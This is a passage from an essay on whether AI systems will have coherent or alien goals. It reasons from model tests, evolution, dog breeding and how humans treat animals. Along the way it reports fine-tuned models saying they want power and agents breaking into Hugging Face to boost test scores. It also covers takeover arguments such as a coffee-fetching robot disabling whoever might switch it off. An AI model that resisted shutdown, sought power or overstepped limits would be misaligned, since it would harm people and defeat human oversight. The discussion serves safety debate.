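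$$e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

An even split between two positions gives a score of 2, and a 19-to-1 split gives about 1.2. The 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5, averaged 1.06.

Models that researchers had trained to misbehave did much worse. One, trained to write insecure code, averaged about 2.4 positions. When asked whether it had goals its developers didn't intend, it answered once that it wanted power and another time that it would break rules to make the world better. A second model was trained on individually harmless facts that together matched Hitler's biography. It often answered as Hitler when asked who it was, but it was just as likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?"

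These models had learned to behave badly in ways that ordinary models don't, but they had hardly acquired a stable set of goals. Their narrow training material may be the reason, since two models trained on politically slanted economics became as consistent as ordinary models when the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary data. A machine that picked up unintended goals during broad training could be far more consistent. The test also favors commercial models, because their developers train them to answer this sort of question consistently.

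### Stable preferences and scattered mistakes

Mazeika and colleagues found in *Utility Engineering* that larger models' stated preferences fit a single ranking better than smaller models' do. Larger models' errors can still be incoherent, because the preference measure compares a model's choices across many pairs of outcomes, with no right answers, while the error measure compares only the mistakes it makes in repeated attempts at one problem. For example, a woman may always prefer tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, and still get a different wrong total each time she adds up a long bill.

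The preferences may be less orderly than they look. Graham and colleagues cite a study in which Elena Ajayi and others improved an option after a model had chosen it. Anyone who would rather have a kayak than a horse should also prefer a kayak with a better paddle to the same horse. Models at every level of ability often failed such tests.

Neither measure tracks whether a model keeps the same aim throughout a long task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a first step toward doing so. The researchers put an agent in small environments with one or more goals, and read from its internal activity where it believed things were and what it planned to do next. They could then judge its actions against its own beliefs. An agent that walks into a wall because it believes there is a door there is wrong about the wall, but may still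 be pursuing its goal.

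## Predicting AI from evolution and from how humans treat animals

Tests on today's models reveal little about the motives of far more capable machines, so people also reason by analogy with living things. Some compare training with evolution, and others look at how humans, the most intelligent animals so far, have treated other species.

### Why people use condoms

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, but the people it produced use contraception. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that humans evolved desires for things like sex and tasty food, which used to lead to descendants, rather than a single overriding desire for descendants.

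Yudkowsky and Soares turned this into a warning about AI in their 2025 book. Training, like natural selection, strengthens whatever produces the right behaviour but cannot directly give a mind the intended goal. They conclude that an AI will pick up strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training but different behaviour once it has more options. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* mentions their comparison with sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies our taste for sugar but provides almost none of the energy that made the taste useful. An AI's favourite outcome might similarly be far from human flourishing.

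This follows only if training goes wrong for the same reason that evolution did. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubted that it would in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, published in November 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic. Natural selection couldn't have made our ancestors want genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas language models learn what honesty and helpfulness are during pretraining, before developers begin to shape their conduct. Quintin Pope had made the point about our ancestors earlier, in *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Carlsmith accepts that a model can understand honesty without caring about it, but he thinks that having the concept so early makes training more likely to build a motive around it.

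This difference is real, but it may not fully explain why people use condoms. Once our ancestors could talk, they presumably had the simpler idea of having many grandchildren. Some, such as kings desperate for heirs, wanted that, but most people's desire for sex never came to depend on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that training differs greatly from natural selection, but they expect the difference to make AIs less like us. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a supplement to their book, argues from the size of the human genome, which has about three billion bases at two bits each, or 750 megabytes. Evolution had to build a brain from so little information that it favoured simple solutions, and a simple way to make an animal look like a good friend is to make it one. Training directly adjusts billions of numbers, which can store an enormous number of conversational habits,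 so a model could learn to sound like a friend without being one, just as it can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

Llama 3.1 405B, the supplement's example of a large model, takes up roughly a thousand times as much space as the human genome if each of its 405 billion parameters uses two bytes. But an adult's brain also holds a vast number of habits that aren't stored in the genome, and most people who learn how to fake friendship still have real friends.

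Using both arguments also creates a tension, because the less training resembles natural selection, the less we can infer about AI from humans' use of condoms. One example is enough to show that an optimising process can produce a mind that wants something other than what the process optimised for, but not how often a different process will do so. The supplement itself advises caution with biological analogies.

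Dog breeding may be a closer comparison to AI training than natural selection is. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* points out that breeders, like AI developers, choose what to reward and control the animals' environment, while natural selection involved no such choices. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression. The essay doesn't claim that a superintelligent dog would be safe, and describes a scenario in which such dogs replace us with owners who love them more and play with them better.

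A breeder doesn't gain full control by choosing what to reward either, as Tryon's fearful rats showed. Developers have had similar surprises, such as when a model trained to write insecure code began saying it wanted power.

### Whether evolution failed

By some measures, humans are one of evolution's greatest successes. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* estimates that we are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape. It argues that if intelligent species tended to abandon reproduction, we might expect to find the remains of others that died out, such as ruined cities built by elephants' ancestors. We have found none. Human desires have produced a population of eight billion, even though people may not think about their genes.

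A commenter on the essay objects that evolution doesn't favour large populations. It favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even when this is bad for the species. Suppose that a gene gives its carriers 10% more surviving young than other animals, but that each copy of it makes life slightly harder for everyone. If *f* is the share of animals that carry the gene, and a population without it exactly replaces itself, the numbers of young per parent might be

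$$\text{carriers: } 1.1(1-0.3f) \qquad \text{others: } 1-0.3f$$

Carriers of the gene always do better than non-carriers, so it spreads until every animal has it. By then each parent leaves only 0.77 young on average, and ten generations later about 7% of the population remains. The essay replies that such a species would die out and be replaced by others, so selection also acts on whole species. That is true, but the commenter thinks selection between species is much weaker.

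*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* suggests that the two sides are partly talking about different things. Humanity as a whole has multiplied, but natural selection favoured individuals who were good at spreading their own genes, and most people today don't devote themselves to that. Most men, for example, don't regularly donate sperm.

Another reply is that fitness was never the target of evolution. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that evolution favoured particular traits, such as a liking for sweet food, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favoured them. People still like sweet food in a world full of supermarkets, so the traits have lasted rather well. If the same holds for AI, a model trained to be honest might stay honest. But a developer who wanted the results of honesty, and not just the habit, could still be disappointed.

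The success of our species is therefore only modestly reassuring. It shows that a process can produce much of what it selects for in creatures that mostly want other things, at least for a while. How successful we are also depends on the measure. Another commenter suggests total body mass, and cattle do even better than we do on that measure because people breed them for food.

### Safe conduct from strange motives

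In his other reply, Carlsmith grants that AIs may have alien motives but questions why that should be fatal. He agrees that if a machine could take over the world and reshape it to suit itself, even slightly wrong goals might leave nothing people value. But developers only need a machine that follows instructions and refuses chances to seize power, which he thinks is easier to build than one they would trust with the universe.

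Carlsmith compares an AI learning a concept like honesty with an image classifier learning to recognise cats. Classifiers must work somewhat differently from human vision, because some altered pictures fool them but not people, yet they get most photographs right, including kinds they never saw in training. Similarly, an AI might care about "schmonesty", a concept that matched honesty throughout the AI's training but differs from it in some odd cases. We may still trust two people who disagree about whether an unusual remark counts as a lie. Carlsmith thinks a slightly wrong concept is much less dangerous when a mind uses it to reject certain actions than when it uses it to create as much of something as possible. For example, recognising an unusual cat takes a less exact idea of cats than making the most catlike picture imaginable.

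Schmonesty can fail when an AI also tries hard to reach a goal. Suppose the AI considers 1,000 plans for making money, of which 100 are dishonest, and schmonesty rejects all but one of the dishonest plans. If the AI chose at random among the 901 plans that pass, it would hardly ever choose the dishonest one. But if that plan is the most profitable, an AI seeking the most profit will choose it every time.

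Carlsmith points out that this problem would arise even for an AI with a perfectly human idea of honesty, which might find a way to take over without lying. He also accepts that people will want some AIs to pursue goals over years, and that a rule against seizing power must be strong enough that the AI won't override it, though a rule that is too strong may make the AI too cautious to be useful.

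He also concedes that current methods will plausibly produce alien motives, which would make it harder to predict what an AI will do in new situations and to tell whether it is only pretending to behave. He is optimistic mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes can help researchers find something safer. He says it "seems extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs to turn down power if they have strange drives.

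Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to face unfamiliar situations constantly, because it will have many more options. Carlsmith answers that developers could raise an AI's intelligence while it has no chance to do harm, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. This plan depends on whether companies are patient and whether their tests can catch an AI that hides its motives.

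When Carlsmith wrote, he knew of no especially worrying case of an AI misbehaving in pursuit of a truly alien goal. Most of the AIs that misbehaved had been trying to finish a task, protect some recognisable value or play a recognisable character. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 don't clearly change that, since they seemed mainly interested in how their test would be scored. But an ordinary motive still led to a crime, so the absence of alien goals is less reassuring than it sounds.

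### Pigs and chimpanzees

People who argue about AI online often point to how humans treat less intelligent animals. We slaughter well over a billion pigs a year, many of which spend their lives in crowded sheds. At most about 300,000 chimpanzees remain in the wild, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests. The argument is that if greater intelligence lets us treat animals this way, a superintelligence might treat us similarly.

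Greater intelligence lets humans use animals for food and labour, but it doesn't explain why they want to. People raise pigs because they like eating pork. Dogs seem to be about as intelligent as pigs, yet in many countries people keep them as pets. A machine would have no appetite for meat and would probably have better sources of labour than people.

Chimpanzees are the better comparison, because people who turn forests into plantations rarely have anything against them. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, we tend to die as a side effect. The argument depends on a machine that wants many resources and doesn't care about us. Our treatment of chimpanzees is good evidence of what happens to a weaker species when a stronger one wants its land, but it is no evidence that a machine will have those traits.

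Chimpanzees also had no part in making us, whereas developers can choose what an AI learns, test it for kindness and keep dangerous systems in a laboratory. This is the biggest difference between the two cases, provided that the developers' methods work and that they use them in time.

Growing concern for animals is some evidence on the other side, because it may show that minds that know and reason more come to care about weaker creatures. The European Union banned the barest cages for hens from 2012. America's National Institutes of Health decided in 2015 to stop supporting invasive research on chimpanzees, and in 2022 Britain recognised octopuses and crabs as sentient in law.

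The record is less encouraging when measured by the number of animals affected. The world produces roughly five times as much meat as it did in the early 1960s, so far more animals live in factory farms now than when hardly anyone campaigned against them. Human brains have also barely changed since then. Campaigners succeeded by appealing to sympathy that people already had, and people could afford to act on it because they had become richer. A machine without sympathy might not act on the same arguments.

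Even slight sympathy could be enough, however, if kindness took few of a machine's resources. Earth intercepts about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so a superintelligence could leave us our sunlight and still have nearly all the sun's output. People who care only a little about chimpanzees still support some reserves for them. In a dialogue on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, one alien bird similarly argues that rich aliens could surely spare a tiny fraction of their wealth for nests with the correct number of stones. The other bird replies that the aliens wouldn't care about correct nests even a little. Much therefore depends on whether training leaves a machine with a little concern for us or none. Language models learn from people who care about other people, so they are more likely to have some concern for us than a machine trained without human data.

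### Humans who obey ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines a stronger party that does want to help the weaker one. He asks how ants could get humans to serve them, and tells the story through a series of memoirs by humans who do. He leaves aside whether ants could really bring this about.

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters but never study the world, so they can't stop disease from killing the colonies. In another, humans have learned to enjoy killing anteaters near ant hills. They breed anteaters by the million and release them beside the colonies, and the ants can't object because they have no concept of an anteater farm.

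Stricter rules also fail. If humans may only give information, they can tell the ants where predators are but can't explain a fungus to them. If humans may only do things that ants would recognise, they can lead infected ants away but can't use a fungicide. If humans may do anything except alter the ant hill, they colonise the galaxy to protect one species on one planet. Finally, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand, and decides to send some of the ants off at close to the speed of light.

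Conitzer worries that a superintelligence would have options our concepts don't fit, so our instructions would guide it badly even if it obeyed them. This is a problem for Carlsmith's hope that AIs can follow instructions safely, though less so for the intermediate AIs he mainly has in mind.

Conitzer admits that the analogy fails in some respects, since humans and ants both evolved and we make AI. It also relies on ants being unable to understand what is going on, whereas people can ask questions, learn new concepts and refuse a plan that nobody can explain to them. If a superintelligence were only as good at every subject as the most gifted person could become at one, we could follow its reasons with enough help. Conitzer doubts that we could, citing our poor intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. But physicists who find quantum mechanics baffling can still use it to design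 a laser, and ants can't make comparable use of a fungicide.

### Orangutans and the urge to dominate

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think that fears of a machine takeover confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, they argued that the two seem to go together because our ancestors were social primates, among whom intelligent individuals could gain rank and have more offspring, but that intelligence does not create the desire by itself. The standard example is the orangutan, which is highly intelligent but lives mostly alone and has no group to dominate.

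Orangutans are not an ideal example. Large males fight each other over females, so a solitary life reduces competition for rank without ending it. But the general point is sound. Bonobos and chimpanzees are about equally intelligent but differ in whom they attack, and some of the people keenest on power aren't especially intelligent.

The conclusion that machines won't seek control also assumes that only an urge to dominate could make them seek it. The instrumental convergence thesis contradicts this assumption. In a public exchange with LeCun in 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and it can prevent this by disabling that person first. Doing so raises its chance of fetching the coffee from 99% to 100%, which gives it a reason to act even without hatred, ambition,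 or a wish to survive.

LeCun answered that designers would build in safeguards. A small one is enough in this example, because the robot will leave a person alone if the penalty for disabling them is even a fiftieth of the value it places on the coffee. It is harder to cover everything the robot might do instead, such as locking the person out of the kitchen. A machine with simple tasks and few options would seldom find such loopholes, but one that planned years ahead might find many.

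Carlsmith said in a December 2025 talk that the argument applies to machines that pursue some long-term outcome tenaciously and creatively, even if they have perfect values. A machine that wanted only the best for everyone might still take over to provide it. Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't make a mind want to rule, but they give no reason to think that an intelligent machine with ambitious plans would leave people in charge.

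### Ghosts and social drives

Zador and LeCun argue that AI would lack the urge to dominate because it didn't evolve. Karpathy goes further, and thinks anyone who pictures a language model as an animal will keep misunderstanding it. He has called the models "ghosts" or "spirits". An animal has one body and learns throughout its life, while a model starts each conversation from the same fixed weights and stops when the conversation ends.

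He uses this to explain why models can be very good at one task and very bad at another. An animal has to deal with many kinds of threat, and failing at any of them may kill it, so natural selection favours broad competence. No model was discarded for failing to count the letters *r* in "strawberry". Companies keep the models that solve problems and please customers, and this commercial pressure favours models that people would miss. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users complained so much that it brought the model back for paying customers within days.

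Karpathy is reasoning by analogy with evolution when he infers from these pressures that models have an urge to collect rewards and crave approval. We should be cautious about such inferences, because a mind may not want what it was selected for. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet they use condoms. Karpathy also admits that the picture is complicated by how much models absorb of what humans have made. A model that has read about thousands of ambitious kings could imitate ambition without any evolutionary history of its own.

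Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, is more pessimistic about minds without evolved drives. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he describes evolution as an outer algorithm that edited the brain's inner algorithm. His later work divides the brain into a large part that learns almost from scratch and a smaller part, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, that determines what feels good or bad. He thinks compassion and the desire for approval depend on circuits in the smaller part. If engineers copied only the learning part and wrote a simple reward for it, they would get a capable mind that cared about nobody. If they wanted it to have human-like social drives, they would have to build them in, and nobody yet knows how the circuits work.

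An experiment with mice supports part of this. Male mice that have never mated often attack pups. In 2014 Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues switched on a particular group of cells near the front of the hypothalamus in such males, and they stopped attacking pups and groomed them instead. Activating this small circuit changed how the mice treated pups without making them more intelligent.

If Byrnes is right, Zador and LeCun's argument is much less comforting, because a machine without evolved drives would lack kindness as well as the urge to dominate. But he is mainly concerned with future machines that learn as brains do, through rewards. Language models may have acquired something like social motives from human writing, without a hypothalamus.

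Without that route, engineers would have to write a reward for compassion, which would be hard. If a machine were rewarded whenever people looked happy, drugging them might produce the most reward.
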